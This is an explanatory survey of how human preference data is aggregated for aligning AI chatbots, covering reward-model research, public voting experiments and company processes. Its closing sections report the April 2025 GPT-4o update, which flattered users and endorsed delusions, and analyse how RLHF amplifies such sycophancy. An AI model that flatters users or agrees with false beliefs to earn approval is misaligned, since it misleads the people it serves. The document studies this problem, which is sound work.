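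Caution favours answers that few people object to, which is sensible for safety. But the version with a mean and standard deviation can penalise an answer for pleasing some people more. Suppose nine people in ten value an answer at 0.5 and the tenth values it at 1. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.15, so the cautious score is 0.20. An answer that everyone values at 0.5 would score 0.5 and win, although nobody prefers it. The version with ten scores avoids this if it learns the true distribution, because the 1st percentile is then 0.5 for both answers.

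Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distributions to detect hidden context. They calculated what fraction of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than the spread within each answer's distribution. For distributions described by a mean and standard deviation, this fraction was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. For distributions over ten scores, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the standards lowered the fraction in both versions, but 0.53 was the result for the mixture in the first version and for the harmlessness labels alone in the second, so a developer would need comparable unmixed data to interpret it.

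### Training for the worst-off group

The two standards in this experiment each supplied about half the labels. When one group is smaller, pooled labels are further from its preferences. Suppose 20% of annotators choose the shorter answer 90% of the time, and the other 80% choose it 30% of the time. The pooled share of choices for the shorter answer is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%, which is 12 points from the majority's figure and 48 points from the minority's.

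Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version for linear rewards. With two groups, let η be one group's share of the annotators and ε the distance between the two groups' preferences. The weights of the pooled reward then differ from that group's own weights by at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D),

where D is an upper limit on the size of an answer's feature list. From this they derive a minimum shortfall in the group's reward, compared with a chatbot trained for that group alone. They call this an impossibility result for training on a single reward. But no single chatbot can be ideal for two groups that want different things, so the chatbot produced by their own method must also fall short for at least one of them.

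The method, MaxMin-RLHF, tries to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible:

1. Start with one reward model for each expected group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refit each model to its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle.
3. Calculate the average reward that the current chatbot earns from each reward model, train it a little towards the lowest, and calculate again.

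The developer has to know which annotator gave each label and choose the number of groups. Step 3 also needs the common zero point that pairwise choices can't supply.

In a small experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. They constructed the comparisons so that 80% favoured the more positive text, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and 20% favoured the shorter one. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced positive and short ones. A review can easily be both positive and short, so this experiment provides little evidence about cases in which satisfying one group means giving another less of what it wants.

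In a larger experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. They first varied the sizes of the groups and measured how often a single pooled reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Majority users per minority user | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average over all users |
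|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Accuracy for the minority fell from 70% with groups of equal size to 42% with a ten-to-one majority, but the average over users was 69% in both cases. A developer who checked only that average would miss this drop. Chakraborty and colleagues count the two groups equally, so the total they report fell to 56.8%.

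They then trained chatbots for three different pairs of groups. GPT-4 compared each chatbot's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging them once by each group's preferences.

| Win rate against the original model (majority / minority) | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, ten-to-one majority | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
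| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, pooled training left the minority with a win rate below 50% against the original model in all three pairs, so by GPT-4's judgment the original model would have served the minority better. MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points. However, its reward models appear to have been trained on equal-sized groups, so the pooled model trained on equal-sized groups is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the gains were 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so these results are weak evidence that the MaxMin step itself helped.

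### Three simulated groups of equal size

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, also fit separate reward models to clusters of annotators, but don't train for the worst-off group. They simulated 60 raters and programmed 20 to prefer concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. The raters followed these preferences 80% to 85% of the time and supplied 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers described each rater by answer length and by the average embedding (a list of numbers representing meaning) of the answers the rater preferred. They then sorted the raters into three clusters and fitted a logistic regression to each cluster's choices, plus one to everyone's choices as a baseline.

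Accuracy on new raters rose from 46.9% with the pooled model to 67.9% with separate models. It rose from 41.2% to 68.8% for the first group, from 56.2% to 63.5% for the second and from 40.3% to 73.1% for the third. The gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 points, and the second group went from the highest accuracy to the lowest.

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets majority preferences dominate, and they label one group the majority and the other two minorities. But each group had 20 raters, so group size can't explain why one did better. The pooled model was also less accurate than a coin flip, which makes it a poor baseline. The test set contained about 240 comparisons, or 80 per group if they were evenly divided, so each group's accuracy has a standard error of 5 or 6 points. The gain in overall accuracy is too large to be chance, but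 the smaller gap between groups might be due to chance. The results suggest that a single linear reward can't fit three conflicting styles and that even rough clustering helps.

### Ensembles that reproduce the split

Sorting annotators requires a record of who gave which label, which many datasets lack. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) introduced the approach mentioned earlier, in which each of several reward functions guides its own chatbot. This approach needs only the share of annotators who preferred each answer in a pair. Each function has a weight, and the set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the combined weight of the functions that score an answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

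Two functions are enough to reproduce the 100 voters' preference shares, which are 51% for A over B, 100% for B over C and 51% for A over C. One function ranks A over B over C and has a weight of 0.51. The other ranks B over C over A and has a weight of 0.49.

The functions in an ensemble may not describe anyone's actual views. Suppose people split evenly on all three pairs of A, B and C. An ensemble with one function that ranks A over B over C and another that ranks them in reverse matches these shares, but so does an ensemble with B over A over C and its reverse. Which rankings people hold cannot be determined from anonymous shares alone.

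The paper proves that a small ensemble is enough, because the number of functions needed for an average calibration error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. It also proves that an ensemble stays nearly calibrated when extreme outliers are left out. This helps if the outliers are mistakes, but it also means an ensemble can leave out a small minority and still be nearly calibrated. Removing functions with a combined weight of 2% and rescaling the rest changes no share by more than 2 percentage points, even if those functions represented everything that 2% of people wanted.

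An ensemble preserves the disagreement, but the developer must still decide which chatbot answers. In the profile of 100, drawing a chatbot at random for each conversation gives A 51% of the time and B 49%. A plurality vote among the functions always gives A, and a Borda count always gives B. The developer could also let each user pick a chatbot.

### How far constructed groups resemble real ones

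The experiments on hidden context, MaxMin-RLHF and clustering all used groups that the researchers had constructed.

| Experiment | Groups | Source of the labels | What the researchers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Two labelling standards | Human annotators and GPT-3.5 | Reward models |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, film reviews | Positive text or short text | A classifier and a length rule | Reward models and chatbots |
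| Chakraborty and colleagues, Tulu2-7B | Three pairs of simulated user types | GPT-4 | Reward models and chatbots |
| Gopinadh and colleagues | Three programmed styles | Simulated raters | Reward models |

The basic effect should carry over to real populations because of how a pooled share is calculated. If a small group consistently disagrees with a large one, the pooled share will be closer to the large group's preference than to the small group's, whoever the annotators are. The size of the effect may be different in real populations, since it depends on how far apart the groups are, and the researchers chose that distance.

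Finding the groups is probably harder with real people than with simulated users. Chakraborty and colleagues' method sorted every simulated user correctly by its fourth round, but Gopinadh and colleagues' clusters only partly matched the programmed groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most people were near the middle, so any boundary between two camps would be partly arbitrary. Even predicting the spread of opinion worked only weakly on MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

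According to Chua and colleagues, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (Ali and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trained model's behaviour can change with the annotators' demographics, how their disagreements are handled, the rating scale and the optimisation method. Recruiting more varied annotators is therefore only part of the solution. Even when a minority is well represented among them, majority labels can still leave out its views.

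### Voting rules compared on real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices but did not train a language model. They fitted a list of weights to each person's comparisons, then used those weights to calculate how that person would fare under different rules. They measured benefit relative to a coin flip between the two options, so a negative figure means the person would be better off with coin flips.

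The data came from four settings. In the first, respondents chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with 412 Food Rescue chose where donated food should go. The other two datasets came from Moral Machine visitors who had answered 100 to 500 dilemmas and from 2,387 Community Alignment annotators who had compared chatbot answers. The researchers reduced each chatbot answer to 15 interpretable features.

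The table shows how far average benefit falls below the best achievable average under random dictatorship, the strategyproof rule that follows a randomly chosen person. It also shows how often the fitted weights predicted choices that the researchers had held back.

| Setting | Accuracy of fitted weights | Average majority margin | Loss under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
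| Chatbot answers | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

Random dictatorship performs worse when opinion is more evenly divided. If 80% of people favour the better of two options, the rule picks it 80% of the time. A coin flip would pick it 50% of the time, so the rule achieves 30 of the 50 percentage points of possible improvement over chance, or 60%. With a 60–40 split, it achieves only 20%.

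Wojtowicz and colleagues call the losses limited because, in theory, they could be almost total. They add that in the kidney and food data, people mostly agree on which features count in an option's favour but differ over how much. In the other two settings, people also disagree about whether a feature counts for or against an option. This difference doesn't fully explain why some settings had larger losses than others, since the loss was higher for food than for chatbot answers.

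The trolley result is the least reliable. The fitted models predicted only 60% of choices, and they were so overconfident that guessing 50% every time would have scored better on log loss, which penalises confident errors (0.69 against 1.005). Errors in the weights make people look more different from one another, which probably inflates the loss. The kidney data are much more reliable. People changed their answer on 6.9% of repeated questions, so no model of an individual could predict more than about 93% of those answers.

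In all four settings, the fitted weights depend on how consistently people answer as well as how strongly they hold their preferences, so the rule with the best average may favour consistent respondents.

### What it costs to protect the worst-off

Ordinary RLHF, random dictatorship and the rule with the best average each left some annotators in the Community Alignment data worse off than coin flips would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues then looked for the best average among outcomes that leave nobody below a chosen floor. Mathematically, this is the same as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The floor removed the worst losses, but raising it lowered the average.

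Most of this burden came from a few people with unusual preferences. Removing any one of them from the data would benefit everyone else, because that person would no longer need to be protected. It is less certain exactly who burdens whom. The researchers estimated these effects separately from two random halves of each person's answers, and the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39 for the chatbot data, compared with 0.90 for the kidney data.

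MaxMin-RLHF protects groups, so its result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Suppose 90 people want detailed answers and 10 want short ones, and each person gets a benefit of 1 from the kind they want and 0 from any other. This example leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

- If the two kinds of people form two groups, the method gives each kind of answer half the time. The average benefit is 0.5, although always giving detailed answers would achieve 0.9.
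- If the groups are two countries, each with 45 people who want detail and 5 who want brevity, the method always gives detailed answers. The average is 0.9, but the 10 get nothing.
- If one more person wants answers in verse and counts as a third group alongside the original two, each kind of answer appears a third of the time and the average falls to 0.33.

The method that protected the 10 in one case ignored them in another, and in a third gave one person as much influence as 90. Guaranteeing each individual a minimum doesn't depend on group boundaries, but it can still let a few people with unusual preferences lower the average for everyone else.

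### When users can have different answers

Personalisation avoids many of these compromises by adapting the chatbot to each user. Gârbacea argues that pooled training aims at an "average user" who may not exist. For example, if 60% of people hold the majority view on each of five unrelated matters of style, only 8% hold it on all five, so a chatbot that always follows the majority would completely suit only 8% of its users.

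Gârbacea reports that personalised models outperform others by 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. Gârbacea also describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and nobody loses. This is plausible for choices such as how technical an explanation should be, but it fails when the answer given to one person affects someone else. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a user asks what tools they need to cut down a stop sign. A chatbot that helped would make the road more dangerous for everyone else.

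Of the four settings that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, only chatbot answers can differ from user to user. Two patients can't both receive the same kidney, a charity can't send the same food to every recipient, and a driverless car with failed brakes must make one decision for its passengers and the pedestrians in front of it. A separate model of each voter can still help in these cases, but the developer must combine the models.

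Personalisation carries risks even when only the user reads the answer. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, in which people mostly see views they already hold; value lock-in, in which the system keeps serving preferences the person might otherwise have outgrown; and psychological manipulation by a system with detailed information about the user. Filter bubbles can also affect people who never use the chatbot, because its users vote and take part in public debate.

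The system must also learn what each user wants. In Community Alignment, an average of 57 comparisons per person was enough to predict about three quarters of each person's other choices, but few users would answer so many questions. Gârbacea suggests learning from conversations, edits and corrections instead. This takes less effort from users, but like any recorded choice, an edit may reflect a passing mood rather than a settled preference.

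To address the risks, Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation, which keeps the same safety limits for everyone and adapts the chatbot to each user within them. These shared limits are still a collective choice. If some users want help with dangerous requests and others want the chatbot to refuse, the developer again needs a rule for deciding whose preferences count.

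## Experiments in which the public votes on AI behaviour

Developers who need one rule for everyone can put it to a public vote. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use voting theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask, and how to combine the answers.

Ideally, developers would ask everyone the system will affect. Since that is rarely possible, they could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let the people affected elect representatives. The feedback should be natural to give, informative about what people want, and usable in training. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically, for example, would be easy for them and easy to train on, but it would reveal nothing about their preferences.

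Conitzer and colleagues propose that several people rank the answers to each prompt, and that an openly chosen voting rule merge their rankings before the reward model learns from them. They also describe a version without reward training. In this version, the chatbot writes many answers to each prompt, a second model predicts how a representative set of people would rate them, and the user sees the winner of this simulated vote.

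The paper offers proposals rather than experiments. Four projects have tried parts of what it proposes, and two of them were already public when it appeared. The projects treat losing views very differently.

### A policy trained to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to design a policy for sharing money. People voted on the policy as a whole, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues' driverless car predicts how people would vote on each decision.

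The policy governs a game for four players. In each round one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive an equal amount each, between 2 and 10 coins. Everyone decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and the policy divides the result. The researchers compared their system's policy with three standard ones:

- The strict egalitarian policy gives everyone an equal share.
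- The libertarian policy returns 1.6 times what each player put in.
- The liberal egalitarian policy pays according to the fraction of their coins that players put in, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10.

The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the policy that won the most votes from these simulated players, tested it on new people, and repeated the process with the new data. In the final tests, people recruited online in Britain and the United States played ten rounds under each of two policies, then voted on which one to play again for money.

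| Rival policy | Votes for the AI system's policy |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Same method, trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57% |
| Human referees, paid for each vote they won | 63% |

The AI system's policy resembled the liberal egalitarian one but returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins. It lost its lead over the liberal egalitarian policy when wealth was most unequal. It won 47.4% of the votes in that condition, and the shortfall from half could be due to chance.

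The votes only set the odds of each policy being played, although Koster and colleagues call this a majority election. If three of the four players chose a policy, the group had a 75% chance of playing it. Under this rule, known as random dictatorship, nobody could gain by voting strategically, and a lone dissenter still had a 25% chance of getting their choice. The training goal gives losing voters no such share, since it counts votes and ignores how strongly anyone feels. If a government simply adopted the winning policy, between a third and nearly half of these voters would get the policy they had voted against.

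In the unequal games, the richest player was a minority of one. The policy trained on self-interested simulations paid mainly the other three, and the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left all four players worse off. The richest player's interests counted because the others needed the coins, so a minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, though they consider the problem less serious in a game where disadvantaged players outnumber advantaged ones. They suggest adding safeguards to the training goal, like the laws that protect minorities. They present the method as a research tool rather than a way for AI systems to govern.

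### Principles that two opinion groups accept

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to write rules for a chatbot and vote on them (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares answers using a written list of principles, called the constitution, and developers train the chatbot on the model's judgements.

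The 1,002 participants matched the adult population of the United States by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not match them by race because they relied on a survey company's records. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding their own. In total, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

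Moderators reduced the statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements they could not understand, and rewrote others where possible. They also removed demands that a constitution cannot fulfil, such as that the AI report illegal activity. The moderators therefore excluded some views before the votes were counted.

The remaining statements competed on a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the voters into opinion groups by how they had voted, and the score for a statement s is

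GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …,

where each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees. There were two groups, of 708 and 386 people by the paper's figures, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

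*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Principles that most participants chose do govern everyone, but a simple majority was not enough for a principle to be included. The hypothetical statements below, scored using the two groups' reported sizes, show whom the extra requirement protects.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All voters agree | Score | Included? |
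|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger group's demand | 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 | No |
| The smaller group's demand | 40% | 95% | 59% | 0.38 | No |
| A statement both groups like | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0.77 | Yes |
| A statement that a scattered 5% all reject and 90% of the others accept | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 0.73 | Yes |

The smaller group can block a rule that three quarters of all voters want, and the larger group can block a rule the smaller group wants, even without opposing it. A "pass" counts against a statement just as a "disagree" does, so a request that matters greatly to a few people fails if most others have no opinion.

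The last row shows a more serious gap, because the score protects only groups that Polis detects. If 5% of people are spread evenly across both groups, a statement can be adopted even if all of them reject it. With three groups instead of two, the same votes would give a score of 0.63 and the statement would fail. The estimates are also rough, because on average no more than about 139 people voted on each remaining statement, and only about 50 of them would have come from the smaller group.

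If neither group's rule on political speech is adopted, the chatbot's behaviour on the subject still depends on the other principles and the rest of its training, so blocking a demand does not make the chatbot neutral. In this experiment, that training included human feedback on helpfulness, which did not come from the vote.

A minority can still get what it needs if most people sympathise. The public constitution included a principle that answers should be accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities, and Anthropic's own constitution did not specifically cover this. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public constitution emphasised objectivity more, and it described good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour.

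Huang and colleagues then trained two chatbots that differed only in their constitution. The chatbots performed about equally on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The one with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. A second score, labelled harmlessness in the paper's text and harmfulness in its table, differed by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to one chatbot winning about 53% of comparisons.

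On opinion-survey questions, however, the chatbot trained on the public constitution matched the views of every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other chatbot. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants may have wanted this, since they had asked for impartiality, but it shows that a model can follow the public's rules and still give answers that don't match the public's opinions.

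Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and concluded that people mostly agree on how chatbots should behave. The format may have encouraged this result, because people voted on each statement separately and could support both free speech and a ban on offensive remarks without saying which matters more. The researchers acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts, that they had no direct measure of how well it followed its constitution, and that their sample was small and entirely American.

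### Statements drafted for the whole group

Agreement may be easier to reach if people can revise a proposal instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested this with a system called the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants discussed British politics rather than rules for AI, but their votes trained the system and decided what it wrote on the group's behalf.

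Groups of about five people each answered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had five steps:

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the drafts.
3. The members ranked the selected statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked a winner.
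4. Each member wrote a private criticism of the winner, and the system drafted revised statements for another vote.
5. The members chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The researchers wanted a voting rule that near-identical drafts could not distort. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, gives the Schulze method as an example. The method compares options through chains of pairwise wins, and each chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. In Mishra's example of a cycle, 55% prefer X to Y, 75% prefer Y to Z, and 70% prefer Z to X. The chain from Y to X through Z has a strength of 70%, and the chain from X to Y has a strength of 55%, so Y ranks above X. Y also ranks above Z, by 75% to 55%, and wins.

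Like a maximal lottery, the Schulze method always elects a Condorcet winner if one exists, so three members of a group of five can decide the result if they share a favourite. The voting rule therefore does little to protect a minority, whose influence has to come from the drafts and the round of criticism.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time, and preferred the revised statements to the originals in about two thirds of cases. Agreement within groups, measured as the share of members on one side minus the share on the other, rose by about eight percentage points on average. It did not rise in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions.

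To measure the minority's influence, the researchers converted each text into numbers and placed it on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements lay 29% of the way from the majority's position to the minority's, in proportion to the minority's size. After the criticism, the revised statements lay 36% of the way.

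This is the best evidence in the four projects that deliberation can help a minority, because it compares statements before and after dissenters responded. But it measures only the text's position relative to the two sides, so a statement that described both sides' concerns and then recommended the majority's policy could also fall between them. Outside raters judged that the system's statements captured the majority's view better than those of human mediators, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. The human mediators had no criticism round, so this comparison does not test how much revision helps.

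Participants also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the initial minority in 20% to 26%. The system gave dissenters more weight in the text, but overall there were fewer of them by the end. Some may have been persuaded, which is the purpose of deliberation, but others may have simply deferred to the group. Tessler and colleagues found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far it moved towards the majority. They infer that the content of the statements caused the change, but this evidence is only indirect.

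A further test used 200 people who matched the British population. Opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for letting asylum seekers enter more easily rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

The way the system chooses drafts can disadvantage minorities. According to the essay, it avoided exact repeats but did nothing else to ensure that the drafts varied. The predicted rankings might also be less accurate for people who use non-standard English. Members can correct a wrong prediction when they vote, but only if they are shown the draft they would have liked. An earlier version of the system could select drafts by average approval or by the approval of the most dissatisfied member. Rankings leave less room for exaggeration, but like other ballots they don't record how strong an objection is.

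Tessler and colleagues list other limits. The system does not check facts and can turn harmful or ill-informed opinions into a harmful or ill-informed statement. They tested it only on small groups of British residents. They add that people may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because they consider the process fair.

The essay warns that seeking approval from larger groups might produce bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, merging the tables' statements ten at a time, and then merging the ten resulting statements. This would make each step easier to check, but repeated majority votes can produce odd results. If six out of ten were enough at every stage, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 well-placed people could decide the final statement against the other 784. The views of a 10% minority with one member at each table might also disappear in the first round.

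### Public input to a company's rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared this document with the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their choices, and scored or wrote criteria for a good answer, but they did not vote on the rules. Three of the answers were meant to cover different realistic opinions about how to respond, which reduces the risk that people with a minority view find no answer they agree with.

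A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was greatest over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Like the average accuracy in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, the 80% average could hide a minority that the rules serve badly. The ranking model is also an imperfect stand-in for the Spec. OpenAI notes that the Spec can be interpreted in several ways, and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation.

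The company looked for possible changes where participants and the ranking model disagreed most. In one approach, a language model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated approach missed this.

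OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared, but it set no vote threshold for adopting a proposal. Its staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and practical constraints. They adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible.

A minority's request could therefore fail before the review because too few people shared it, and a widely shared request could fail during the review. The company's veto may protect people whom a popular rule would harm. OpenAI gives the example of rules that could allow mass manipulation, a danger that participants could not see when they judged one answer at a time. But the people at risk cannot use the veto themselves.

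OpenAI accepts that disagreement among participants matters but leaves it to future research. It also did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether the participants would have recognised them as their own.

In a January follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria drawn from participants' values. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that the researchers had not used to build them. Developers can use the criteria to examine why a crowd preferred an answer, which neither a ranking nor a consensus score shows. They would still have to decide what to do when people's criteria conflict.

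### How a losing view could keep some influence

Huang and colleagues considered keeping every statement, rather than dropping those below a threshold, and using each one in training in proportion to its support. A statement with a score of 0.38 would guide half as many comparisons as one with 0.76. This would restore the smaller group's demand from the table above, but also the larger group's demand that the threshold had blocked.

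For questions of opinion, Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting rules that select a small set of answers that together represent the voters. The chatbot would then list these answers as typical views. This works less well when the chatbot has to act, since it cannot both carry out a request and refuse it.

A small group can also win outright if voters think it knows more. In *What are human values* (2024), 500 Americans considered divisive questions, such as how a chatbot should advise someone about abortion, and voted on which values were wiser. The values of people with relevant experience, including women who had sought such advice, often ranked highest, although the researchers had not named anyone as an expert. Most participants (89%) considered the result fair. Such a win depends on other voters recognising the group's experience, so a minority that the majority distrusts benefits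 less.

When no shared answer is acceptable to every group, each group could have its own AI system. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. They warn that it could divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals might come into conflict. Separate systems also don't help a national government that needs one system for all its citizens.

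## Deployed systems steered or ranked by user votes

People who take part in a public vote on AI behaviour know they are helping to set rules. Someone who clicks the thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is probably thinking only about that answer, but developers can train the next model on the click. Other users vote on which of two models answered better, and companies use the rankings in advertising. Both of these kinds of vote can mislead even when they are honest. Rankings also give anyone who profits from a high position a reason to manipulate the votes or how they are used.

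### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) to limit the damage. The next day, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

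In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the feedback entered training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several weighted reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

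A change in weights can do this even if no user votes differently. In a hypothetical example, the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the ratings have 25% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.075 overall. If they have 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.06. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and the tilt strength is 10, this change in weight raises the share of flattering answers from 32% to 65%.

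### Why OpenAI's checks missed the flattery

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, as did A/B tests with a small number of users. A few of the experts who test each model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and its Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update.

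The A/B tests were a weak check because they relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained to earn high ratings will also do well on a test that uses those ratings. The testers' impressions were the only evidence against the update that didn't depend on what users liked.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, to give hands-on testing more influence, and to try some updates on volunteers first. It also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. OpenAI did not commit in either explanation to stop training on thumbs ratings. It still considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

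### How preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They use a narrow definition, in which an answer is sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user has expressed. Let p be the share of such agreeing answers that the starting model gives to a prompt. Training changes this share by

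p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. As before, β is the tilt strength and r is the reward. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a model that almost always corrects the user changes little. If training triples the odds of an agreeing answer, a 50% share of agreeing answers rises to 75%, but a 1% share rises only to about 3%.

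The difference in reward comes from the annotators' choices. To measure the annotators' bias, Shapira and colleagues pair each agreeing answer with each correcting one, convert the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, and average the results. When the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones if and only if this average is positive.

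That average predicts the direction of change only when training is weak. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer each of nine out of ten agreeing answers to the correction, but only 1% prefer the tenth, which is absurd. The average log-odds are about −0.09, so the correction has the higher average reward, and a developer who compared only average rewards would expect training to make agreement rarer. It does so only at tilt strengths below about 0.1. At a tilt strength of 10, a model that began by agreeing half the time would agree 98% of the time, because the nine plausible answers all score above the correction.

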